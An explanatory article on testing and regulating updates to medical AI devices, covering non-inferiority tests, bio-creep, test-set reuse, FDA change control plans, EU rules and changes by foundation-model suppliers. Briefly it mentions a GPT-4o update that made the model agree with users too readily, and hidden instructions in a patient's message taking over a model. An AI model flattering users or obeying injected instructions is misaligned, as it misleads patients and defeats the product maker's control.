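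The second rule, known as a **non-inferiority** test, needs a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues tried a cautious version of it on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 3 percentage points for each digit. The rule rejected every update, including some that were more accurate on average. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit, which gave a margin of error of about 41 percentage points. An update would therefore have had to improve accuracy on each digit by 38 points, which was impossible because the old version was already right about 95% of the time. Their method would need about 6,700 images of each digit to approve an update that performed exactly as well as the old version on the test, though less cautious methods need fewer.

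Re-validation can cost less if experts label only some of the cases. When the old and new versions give the same yes-or-no answer on a case, they are both right or both wrong, so the case can't affect which is more accurate. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) therefore sends experts only the cases on which the versions differ. If they differ on 200 of 10,000 scans, experts read those 200. If the new version is right on 120 of them and the old one on 80, the new version is more accurate by 40 scans in 10,000, or 0.4 percentage points. This method doesn't work for the AUROC or calibration, because retraining slightly changes nearly every predicted risk.

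### How acceptable updates add up

Makers need some tolerance for lost performance, because few updates improve everything at once. But small losses can add up if each version is compared only with the one before it. Suppose each update may lower AUROC by up to 0.02. Ten updates that each lower it by 0.015 would all be acceptable, but together they would take the model's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.70.

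Drug researchers call this **bio-creep**. It can happen when each new drug only has to be shown to be not much worse than the last one approved. The FDA proposed letting software makers release some updates under a protocol approved in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) then studied bio-creep in software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They simulated a device judged on sensitivity and specificity. A new version was acceptable if it was no more than 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one.

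They compared six approval rules. In one simulation, the developer's proposals got slowly worse. Each was 0.025 worse than the current version on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the two measures switched places from one proposal to the next. In another, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The last two columns show the specificity of the version in use at the end. Sensitivity was nearly the same.

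| Rule | What a new version has to show | Slow decline | Rise, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| Blind | Nothing | No better than chance | 0.712 |
| Baseline | Acceptable compared with the first version | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Reset | Acceptable compared with the current version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| BAC (bad approval count) | Acceptable compared with every version approved so far, under a cap on expected bad approvals | 0.781 | 0.799 |
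| BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) | As for BAC, but proven improvements loosen the cap | 0.782 | 0.799 |

Reset, the rule most people would think of first, allowed bio-creep. It approved about nine updates during the slow decline, and the device lost about 0.07 on both measures. Baseline prevents this by comparing every update with the first version, so the losses can't add up. In the example with ten updates, it would reject the second, which is 0.03 below the original. But if a device has improved a lot, Baseline lets it lose most of that improvement. Comparing each candidate with every earlier approved version deals with both problems.

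The stricter rules delay good updates. When the developer kept retraining on a growing dataset, all the rules that allowed updates ended with a specificity of about 0.95. But average specificity over the whole period was 0.928 under Blind and only 0.858 under BAC, because BAC required stronger evidence before allowing an update, and patients used an older version in the meantime.

BAC did badly in one simulation where conditions kept changing, so that a new version could look better than its predecessor for a while even though it was worse on average. BAC finished with a specificity of 0.632, compared with 0.772 for a device that was never updated. This limit matters for hospitals, since makers often retrain a device because conditions have changed. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could review the device thoroughly every couple of years and an automatic rule could handle the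 updates in between.

Bio-creep may be slower in practice than the calculated 0.015 at a time. To show that a loss of 0.015 is within a tolerance of 0.02, a maker must measure it to within 0.005, and few medical test sets are large enough. The danger is greater when makers compare two scores and ignore the margin of error.

### Twenty chances to be wrong

Even a good test sometimes approves a bad update. If each bad update has probability η of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of G bad updates gets through is

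1 − (1 − η)^G

With η = 0.05 and G = 20, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If only five of the twenty updates were bad, it would be about 23%.

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, limit the total by making each test stricter than the one before. Update number r gets this share of the overall risk:

share(r) = total risk × 6 / (π² × r²)

If the total allowed chance of a false approval is 5%, the first update may have a 3.0% chance, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many updates follow. The number of test cases needed for update r grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of r.

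Sun and colleagues tested the shrinking budget on two AI systems that analyze data, one for comparing drug products and one for deciding whether to launch features in a shopping app. Another model kept proposing changes to each system. The target for false positives was 5%. Without checks, the rate reached 9.8% in one system and 18.3% in the other. With the shrinking budget, it stayed at or below 4.5%. However, the researchers could simulate new test data whenever they wanted, while a hospital has to wait for new patients.

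### How a test set wears out

Enrolling new patients takes time, so makers are tempted to test the next version of a model on the old test set. IDx-DR's maker tested its new version on stored photographs from the original trial. Reusing a test set once is fairly safe if the developers haven't used it to tune the new version, but reusing it many times is not, because the developers learn something about that particular set of patients from each result.

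*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) shows how quickly the damage can build up. Its simulated developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer changed the weight on one irrelevant variable at a time, submitted each changed model to the same test of 100 cases, and learned only whether it had passed. If it had, the developer moved that weight further in the same direction.

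After 50 submissions, there was a 75% chance that at least one inferior model had passed. On average, the tests indicated that the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025. This developer was trying to exploit the test, and 100 cases is a small set, so most real developers would do less damage. But a developer who keeps whichever model scores best, with no intent to cheat, is following much the same procedure.

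Developers can overestimate a model's performance even before they reuse test data for later updates, if they choose the best of many candidates and judge it on the same data. The

winning score is usually due partly to luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, accepted every update that improved a validation score and then checked each on separate data. Across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates failed to improve performance or made it worse. That share was 38% to 64% for validation gains of half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points.

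BRIDGE, the procedure Sunaryono proposes, divides the data into three parts, chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this so that each part is used for testing. It accepts the update only if the low end of the estimated gain is above a set minimum. On 12 sets of past clinical data, the share of accepted updates that were false improvements fell from 20% to zero. However, BRIDGE evaluates each update separately and doesn't prevent the data from becoming a less reliable test as it is reused for many updates.

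When one test set is used repeatedly, Feng and colleagues recommend telling the developer only whether each update passed. This limits what the developer can learn, but the developer can still base each update on the earlier results. Over 15 updates, there are 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 different models that the developer might submit. Dividing a 10% risk of error equally among them would allow each test an error risk of only about three in a million, and hardly any update could pass.

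They therefore let an approved update pass its share of the risk to later ones, and they account for how similar successive versions usually are. In a simulation with 800 test cases and a developer whose updates were mostly good, the simplest correction approved two of 15 possible updates, and the final AUROC was 0.75. The best method approved 5.5 on average, and the final AUROC was 0.80. This method requires developers to describe in advance how they would update the model if nobody looked at the test results.

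A new test set avoids the problem, but collecting one can require a very large number of patient visits when the outcome is rare. In the emergency department data that Siddappa and colleagues used, 2.3% of patients went to intensive care or died. Collecting 150 such cases, as many as Burgon and colleagues had in each test set, would take about 6,500 visits. Only about six of those 150 patients would have no laboratory results. Collecting 150 cases without laboratory results would take about 150,000 visits, nearly twice the 78,475 that Siddappa and colleagues drew from three years of records.

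A maker also can't train on the patients it sets aside for testing, at least until it retires the test set. Measuring retention requires reusing the old test sets for every update. If developers adjust the model to improve its retention, those sets will also become less reliable as tests.

### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

A large, new test set can still mislead if the model has influenced what happened to the patients in it. The sepsis model from the previous section flagged 20 patients with a true risk of 50%. Doctors treated them all, and only two developed sepsis. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will estimate a 10% risk for such patients. Doctors who trust it will stop giving the extra treatment, and half of similar patients will get sepsis. Retraining again would bring the warning back, and the cycle could repeat.

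*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines this as an outcome feedback loop: a decision changes the outcome, and the outcome then becomes training data.

Testing the new version on similar records would not reveal the mistake. One common measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (counted as 1 or 0). A lower score is better. For the flagged patients the scores are:

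| | Old version (predicts 50%) | Retrained version (predicts 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| On the hospital's records, where 10% got sepsis | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Without extra treatment, when 50% would get sepsis | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The retrained version looks much better on the records, but the comparison fails because the records show how often patients get sepsis when doctors act on the old model's warnings. Doctors need to know what will happen if they do nothing. Both versions were tested on the same patients, so the comparison has none of the faults discussed so far, and a manufacturer measuring learning in this way would approve the update.

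One remedy is to retrain only on patients who didn't get the extra treatment. As with monitoring, this works only if enough high-risk patients go untreated and doctors aren't choosing whom to treat based on factors missing from the records. A randomized trial is a better source of training data while it lasts. In BEACON's trial, for example, some patients' doctors don't see the alarms, so the alarms haven't altered those patients' outcomes.

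In their study of nausea after surgery, Feng and colleagues add that a hospital should not use the same patients to update a model and to monitor it. Otherwise a patient's outcome affects the next version's predictions, and the monitor's calculations are no longer valid. The hospital can avoid this by using each new patient for only one of the two purposes, though this leaves less data for each purpose. The nausea model stayed well calibrated through the pandemic when the researchers kept retraining it, whereas the locked version set off the monitor's alarm. This is encouraging, but the test replayed past records, so the model's predictions had no influence on who got the drugs.

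## Approving changes before they are made

The researchers could retrain the nausea model whenever they liked, but the maker of an approved device often needs the regulator's permission first. IDx-DR's maker waited about nine months for clearance of a new version. A company that retrained its model every three months would finish at least two more versions in that time, while hospitals went on using the oldest one. Letting companies release updates without approval would be faster, but the regulator's original approval would soon apply only to a version no longer in use. In one of the bio-creep simulations, a device whose developer could update it without any checks ended up no better than chance.

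A **predetermined change control plan** (PCCP) is a compromise between the two. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. If a later change is in the plan and passes its tests, the maker can release it without a new application.

### What a plan contains

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the three parts of a plan and illustrates them with invented products. One examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its maker designed and tested it for certain X-ray machines and wants to add others. The FDA uses letters instead of numbers for the thresholds, so the numbers below are made up.

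The *description of modifications* lists each planned change. Here, the maker would retrain the model on images from other companies' X-ray machines. The model would still look for the same problem in the same kinds of patient. The maker also has to state how often it expects to update the model, whether people or software will release the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA advises makers to list only a few specific changes, all of which they can test.

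The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker might collect 500 X-rays showing misplaced tubes from the new machines and 500 from the old ones, at hospitals that supplied no training images, and keep both sets away from the developers. It could then apply a non-inferiority test with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Suppose the retrained model finds 450 of the 500 misplaced tubes on the old machines (90%) and 445 on the new ones (89%). The measured difference is −1 point, with a standard error of 1.94, so the low end of the estimate is

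−1 − 1.645 × 1.94 = −4.2

This is above −5, so the model passes. If it had found 435 on the new machines (87%), the low end would have been −6.3 and the model would have failed, even though the measured loss would have been only 3 points.

The model must also still work on the old machines. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent previous version, which helps prevent bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive updates.

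If the model fails, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. Hospitals keep the old version and can't use the product on new machines. The maker may test again if an investigation shows that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as mislabeled images. That is reasonable, but every retest gives a bad update another chance to pass. A maker that releases a significant change without following the plan will probably need a new application, and the FDA can go to court to have the product seized.

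The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. For example, a maker might plan to extend its model to portable X-ray machines, which may produce poorer images of the patients who are too ill to move. If the maker also plans to raise the model's sensitivity, the two changes together might fill the top of the queue with false alarms from the new machines.

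The FDA's examples also show where a plan stops:

| Invented product | A plan can cover | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable intensive care patients | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside a set margin | Predicting instability before it starts |
| Skin lesion software | More smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use |
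| Feeding tube software | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Finding collapsed lungs as well |
| Ventilator advice | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, if the maker judges it against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

The last row shows how strict the arrangement is. The manufacturer is making the change the FDA agreed to, but the FDA agreed to it on the basis of a particular test.

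### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve software analyzes CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorized it in 2024, along with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that its maker, IMVARIA, developed under the plan. This version adds another neural network, which also takes account of the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity measurement is missing, the software uses the first version.

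The new version had to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, the same thresholds as the first. It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first version on either measure. The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
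| Patients without it whom it cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The update passed. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and we can infer from the figures that the new one was right about eight of them. This gain is small enough to be due to chance.

The 30% sensitivity threshold was stricter in practice than the 10-point margin, which could allow a version that found 31% of cases to count as no worse than one that found 41%. With 83 patients who have the disease, it takes about 33 correct detections to show at the usual 5% level that sensitivity is above 30%, and the first version had made only 34.

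The case shows that a plan can cover a fairly large change, including new kinds of input. But most of the evidence comes from the maker, and the test patients came from registries and trials that collected their data between 2005 and 2018. The test can show that the new version matches the old one on those patients, but not that either version still works well on today's patients and scanners.

### From proposal to law

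The FDA proposed these plans in its 2019 discussion paper. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022, in a section that covers all medical devices, not only those with AI. Unlike the law, the FDA's guidance for AI devices is not binding. The FDA published a draft in April 2023 and the final version on December 4, 2024. It reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for the same three parts.

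The guidance covers models that update automatically, including those that learn continuously. The FDA says it "will consider" plans for such updates, which it describes as more complex, and that makers may find it helpful to set guardrails on how far the model can change. In a January 2025 webinar, FDA officials confirmed that the guidance also applies to generative AI, although it has no advice specific to that technology (FDA, *Final Guidance*, 2025, transcript). They encouraged makers of automatically updating or generative AI products to consult the agency before applying.

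This allows for continually learning models in principle but doesn't show how one could be approved. The protocol has to test changes against fixed criteria, on data that the developers haven't used. If a model changed after every patient, software would have to run that test after each change, and the test set would become less reliable with reuse. Testing changes in batches would be more practical, but the result would be an adaptive model with very frequent releases. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

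A plan can also let a model adapt separately at each hospital. This could help where patients or equipment differ, but each local version needs its own evidence. A hospital that sees 20 misplaced feeding tubes a year would take 25 years to collect 500 cases.

### Why do so few devices have one?

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) counted how many of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. It found 43, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

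The researchers also checked each plan for four elements: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. All four were reported in 72% of cases. Since they worked from FDA databases, a missing element may only mean that the public summary left it out. Even so, about a tenth of the plans had no reported list of modifications, so a hospital buyer could not look up which changes to expect. Of the notification plans, 70% used changes to the labeling or instructions, and only 30% used direct correspondence. A hospital that doesn't reread the instructions could easily miss an update and then misread a sudden jump on its monitoring chart.

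Dabek and colleagues describe the barriers to using plans as "unidentified", and there are several candidates.

Timing probably explains some of the shortfall. The law was days old when the period began, and the FDA did not issue final guidance until nearly two of the three years had passed. Companies often design a device and its studies well before they apply. If timing is the main reason, the share should rise among devices authorized in 2026 and 2027.

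The count may also be too low. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a study of devices authorized in 2024, warns that relying on public summaries may lead researchers to underestimate how many devices have plans. Some companies may have proposed a plan and then dropped it to start selling sooner, because the FDA can authorize a device without its plan if the agency and the company can't resolve their differences.

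Other companies may not have wanted a plan. Plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need a new application. A company gains nothing from a plan if it expects to make only minor changes or if its next step is a new use for its product. Any other company that wants a plan has to design tests and agree on thresholds for changes it may never make.

Officials said at the webinar that a company must file a new application to add a plan to a device already on the market. That may well put some companies off, but it is a weaker explanation here because all 794 devices had just been through an application that could have included a plan. Inexperience isn't an obvious explanation either, since Dabek and colleagues found the process generally accessible to companies with different amounts of experience.

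They suggest that low use may be a missed opportunity to improve devices. That depends on how many of the other 751 devices needed improvements that their makers delayed or abandoned, which nobody seems to have counted. A survey of makers and figures on plans that companies proposed and then withdrew would help separate these explanations.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union will regulate changes to medical AI under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers the device, and the AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes most AI-enabled medical devices. Independent organizations called notified bodies assess these devices, a job the FDA does itself in the United States.

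Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Makers must also limit the risk that a system's biased outputs will feed back into its later inputs, a problem much like the sepsis model's retraining loop.

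The European exemption is therefore similar to the American one, and clearer about continual learning. But the Act gives much less detail about what makers should document than the FDA's guidance does, so a lot will depend on standards and the notified bodies.

Khan and Saeed (2026) explain in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act supplements the device regulation rather than replacing it, and that makers can meet both sets of requirements through one quality system. Under the device regulation, however, a notified body has to approve changes to the devices it has certified if they could affect safety or performance. The regulation's 2017 text has no matching exemption for planned changes, so retraining that the maker planned in advance might need no new assessment under the AI Act but still need approval under device law.

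As of December 2026, this conflict has not yet arisen. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that prioritizes emergency calls, from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, including most AI-enabled medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. The previous date for these products was August 2, 2027. Until the new date, a European maker that retrains a medical device has to satisfy device law but not yet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

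The overlap may also shrink before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes. Parliament and the Council rejected the exemption in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, so the Act still applies to devices in full. But the Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular requirements where device law gives equivalent protection. In *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, Taylor Wessing expected lawmakers to settle most of the overlap in a separate revision of device law.

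The United Kingdom endorsed the idea of these plans in 2023, when its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five guiding principles for them. Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* presents the principles as a step toward international harmonization. They have no legal force of their own, so unlike the US statute, they don't excuse a maker from any application or assessment that national law requires.

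### Drift does not trigger change control

A plan can cover only changes that somebody foresaw. A company could have planned for the switch to ICD-10 diagnosis codes, because hospitals knew about it in advance, but nobody could have written a protocol in 2018 for retraining on patients with COVID-19. A company may also have no warning of changes that others make, such as a laboratory's new test kit or a supplier's new version of a foundation model.

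A more basic problem is that change control starts when the maker decides to change the device, but drift happens without any decision. The four systems that Kopanitsa followed got worse although nobody had changed them, so there was no new version to test and nothing to submit under a change control plan or the ordinary rules.

In 2024, FDA officials argued for checking how well AI performs in the places where people use it, a view that the FDA has quoted in its own slides. A change control plan can help with this. The FDA recommends that makers specify what will prompt them to retrain a model, such as observed drift, how they will monitor the device, and how they will respond if its performance falls. But the plan is optional, and about 95% of recently authorized AI devices lack one. The FDA also does not count it as a deviation if a maker never carries out the planned changes. A company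 with permission to retrain a declining model can therefore leave it as it is without breaching the plan, although its general duties to keep the device safe still apply.

Drift can also make the plan's main safeguard block a better version. Suppose the feeding tube software found 90% of misplaced tubes when the FDA authorized it, and the plan requires every new version to find at least 88%. Over the next few years, hospitals change how they take the X-rays, and the old version finds only 80%. The maker retrains the model on recent images, and the new version finds 86%. That is below 88%, so the maker can't release it under the plan, and hospitals keep the version that finds 80%.

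Refusing a doubtful update is safe only if the version in use still works about as well as it did when it was approved. A better plan would also set a minimum performance level for that version, measured on recent patients, and specify what the maker will do if performance falls below it, such as warning hospitals or suspending the product. The FDA asks makers whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. This is a good remedy for a bad update, but it would not help when the earlier version is the one whose performance has fallen.

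## Systems built on a model that another company controls

A device maker can go back to an earlier version only if it has kept a copy. IDx-DR's maker had its old results and could compare the new software with them. A company that builds on a foundation model often has no copy of it. Its software sends each request over the internet to the model's developer, and the answer comes from whichever version the developer is running at the time.

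### Who controls what

A clinic might buy a product that reads patients' messages and marks each one urgent or routine. One company trained the product's language model and runs it. Another wrote the software around the model and sells the product. An engineering firm that buys software to turn pump maintenance logs into work orders is in much the same position as the clinic.

| | Model developer | Product maker | Clinic or engineering firm |
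|---|---|---|---|
| Can change | The model, its safety filter, and how long each version stays available | The prompt, the tools, the document search and the choice of model | Local documents, settings and how staff use the product |
| Usually knows about | Its own changes, but little about their effect on patients or pumps | Its own changes, and the developer's if somebody announces them | What goes wrong in practice, and whatever the maker announces |
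| Answers for | What its contracts promise | The safety and effectiveness of the finished product | Choosing the product carefully and using it properly |

The product maker has to prove that its product is safe but often can't see how the model works. The clinic is usually the first to see what happens to patients, but it may not know that anything has changed.

This division of responsibility is not settled. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reported that members of an FDA advisory committee disagreed about whether the manufacturer or the health system should be responsible for generative AI devices. Some members doubted that the FDA should be involved at all, because it doesn't regulate how doctors practice.

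### Six ways the product can change

Product makers often specify a model by a general name, which the model's developer can reassign to a newer version. The product then runs on a model with different parameters, even though its maker hasn't changed its own software.

Many developers screen questions and answers with a separate safety filter, and changing that filter can alter a product's behavior even if the language model stays the same. Suppose a clinic uses a model to sort patient messages by urgency, and the developer tightens its filter to block discussion of drug overdoses. A patient writes that she has taken twelve painkillers since breakfast and feels sick. The clinic's software would previously have received the answer "urgent", but now it receives a refusal. If it labels any answer it can't interpret as "routine", her message goes to the end of the queue.

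When the developer retires an old version of a model, every product that uses it has to switch to another by the retirement date, even if the old version was working well.

The product maker's prompt might include the instruction "when in doubt, mark the message urgent". If nurses complain about too many urgent messages, someone can revise the prompt in a minute by deleting that line.

The product searches a document store of the clinic's own protocols and gives the model the passages that seem relevant. If the clinic uploads a new chest pain protocol without removing the old one, the answer depends on which of them the search finds. The administrator who uploaded the new protocol has changed how a medical product behaves, but probably thinks of the upload as routine filing.

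Some agents store notes in memory between tasks. For example, if a nurse repeatedly downgrades messages about rashes to "routine", the agent may record that as her preference. It may then start by assuming that the next message about a rash can wait, even if the patient also has a fever and a stiff neck.

Of these, only a new model version, or a retirement that forces one, has to change the model's parameters. In its discussion paper, the FDA recognizes the wider problem. Hall Render's list of the components mentioned in the paper also includes the user interface and the logic that coordinates the parts.

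The ordinary rules are poorly suited to these changes. Lenz explains that US quality rules require makers to re-verify a device when its design changes, but that a generative product may change or drift without a discrete modification. A supplier's unannounced update is a discrete modification, but the person who would start the re-verification works for a different company and may not know about it.

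### How much does behavior change?

The best-known measurements are now mostly of historical interest. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released three months apart:

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones (correct answers) | 84% | 51% |
| Sensitive questions (share it answered) | 21% | 5% |
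| Writing code (share that ran exactly as delivered) | 52% | 10% |

Much of the apparent collapse in coding ability came from a change in formatting. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, so the code failed when the whole answer was run. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the original prime number test contained only primes, so a model could go from passing to failing just by changing its usual guess. Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers, and the figures above come from that revised test.

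Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that a change in behavior is not the same as a loss of ability. They were right, but a change in behavior can still break a product. If the maintenance software passes the model's output straight to another program, an extra line of formatting stops the work orders as surely as a bad answer would.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that the share of language models' answers to medical questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to about 1% for models from 2025. The study compares generations of models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any single update, and an answer without a disclaimer may still be correct. But a product maker that had relied on the model to include a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" would have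 lost most of those disclaimers by moving to newer models.

Changing the instructions can affect a system's results as much as changing the model. In the audit of note-writing products described earlier, rewording an automated judge's prompt produced a larger change than any in the GPT-4 table, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

Developers can miss such changes in their own tests. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model agree with users too readily. The company later said that its evaluations had generally looked good before the release, but that none of those used to decide on the launch specifically tested for this behavior. The flaw would matter a great deal in a clinic, where a model might agree with a patient who wants to stop taking his heart medicine.

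An unchanged average can also hide changes in which cases a model gets wrong. Suppose the old and new versions each mark 300 of 10,000 messages wrongly, with only 100 errors in common. Both score 97%, but the new version gets 200 messages wrong that the old one got right. Nurses who had learned where the old version was weak will be looking for errors in the wrong places.

None of this shows how often an update harms patients, and research on medical agents won't show it soon. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies and found that most of the evidence still comes from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert assessments. A product maker therefore has to measure how each update affects its own product.

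### Four ways to keep control

Many developers let customers fix the version of a model they use instead of always getting the latest. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate with their supplier for this and for notice of changes. Fixing the version takes little effort at first and prevents the most obvious surprise, an unexpected change to the model itself. The safety filter may still change, because the developer can run it separately, and fixing the version doesn't prevent changes to prompts, documents or memory.

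Suppose the developer gives six months' notice before retiring the model version that a product uses. The product maker needs three months to test the replacement, and the FDA then takes nine months to clear it, as it did for IDx-DR's update. For the last six of those twelve months, the maker has no cleared product to sell. A predetermined change control plan could remove the nine-month wait, but the maker would have to write it before the replacement model exists, so it could specify only the tests that the model must pass.

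A product maker that stays on one version of a model can also miss fixes. If somebody discovers that hidden instructions in a patient's message can take over the model, the model's developer may fix the flaw only in newer versions. The maker then has to choose between keeping a version it has tested but knows is flawed and switching to a repaired version it hasn't tested. Sometimes it can block the attack in its own software while it tests the newer version.

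**Notice by contract.** Hall Render suggests that companies check their contract terms on versions, notice of updates, audit rights, incidents and what happens if the service stops. The contract has to define what counts as a change. Otherwise, a developer might reasonably think that "model update" doesn't cover a change to its safety filter, and the clinic with the overdose message would get no warning.

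Notice of a change is also little use unless the maker has time to act on it. If the developer emails on Monday about a change on Tuesday, the maker will know why its product is behaving oddly but won't have been able to prevent it. The maker needs the right to run the old and new versions side by side until it has finished testing. A large hospital supplier may be able to get that right, but a start-up with two customers probably has to accept the developer's standard terms.

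In 2024 Innolitics published a draft submission asking the FDA whether running the same performance test every night would be enough to detect unexpected changes a cloud company makes to a model. The firm sells this kind of work, but the idea is good because it doesn't rely on anyone keeping a promise.

Variation from run to run makes it harder than it sounds. Suppose the maker of the message-sorting product stores 1,000 messages and compares each night's answers with those on record. In the San Diego sepsis system, two answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time. At that rate about 46 of the 1,000 answers would differ on a night when nothing had changed, give or take seven or so. An alarm at 66 differences would go off falsely every year or two, which is tolerable. Here is what it would catch:

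| Answers that the update really changes | Expected differences that night | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | Well under 1% |
| 2% | 64 | A little under half |
| 5% | 91 | Over 99% |

Two percent of messages could include every message about chest pain, so the maker should add extra, reworded copies of the dangerous cases to the test and count them separately, with a lower alarm limit. Even then, patients could use the changed product for up to a day before anybody knows, because the test runs only nightly.

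The nightly run costs little, and the maker needs experts only after an alarm, to decide whether the new answers are worse. The maker also has to ensure that the developer doesn't train on the test messages it receives every night, or the suite will gradually become a test of the model's memory. The suite can detect only the faults it tests for, as OpenAI's experience with flattery showed.

**Hosting an open-weight model.** Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. Google's MedGemma is one such model, and *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists it among those that supply the reasoning for medical agents. A product maker that runs such a model on its own computers decides when to change or retire it. The maker can still run the old version ten years later, and can test the old and new versions on the same patients at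 any time.

A maker that downloads a model's parameters and runs the model itself takes over most of the developer's work. It has to pay for enough computers to handle the busiest hour of the week, write its own safety filter and look out for security flaws. It still can't tell from the parameters what data the developer trained the model on. The model may also be weaker than the best one available through a supplier, in which case the maker accepts some loss of accuracy in exchange for fewer unexpected changes later.

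For most products, fixing the model version seems the right starting point, with a contract that guarantees an overlap between old and new versions and a nightly test to check that the supplier keeps to it. The argument for self-hosting is strongest where a sudden withdrawal of the supplier's model would be dangerous and a smaller model performs well enough.

### What the FDA is asking

The FDA has not decided how to oversee changes to generative AI-enabled medical devices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's discussion paper covers three sources of change: the device maker's updates, the continuing evolution of the model, and updates by an outside developer. The agency is considering controls that range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorization before the change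 takes effect.

The FDA devotes question 24 of 26 to supplier-initiated changes, asking how makers should detect and evaluate them. Covington notes that the FDA mentions contracts and technical controls as possible means. Hall Render adds that makers could use the tests a product passed before approval as a baseline and repeat them after each change.

The strictest option, requiring authorization before a significant model change takes effect, works only if the maker can refuse the change in the meantime. The maker of a product that always uses the developer's latest model can't do that, so in practice this option would require makers to fix the version or host the model themselves. The loosest option relies on the maker to write a note about each update, which it can't do if it hasn't noticed the update.

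### A confidential file for each model

The paper also suggests a *Foundation Model Device Master File*, in which a model's developer would voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model. A device maker with the developer's permission could then cite the file in its own application, and FDA reviewers could read it without the device maker seeing it.

Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the FDA has a similar arrangement for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to show its recipe to the drug companies that buy them, but the FDA needs to know what is in a capsule that patients swallow.

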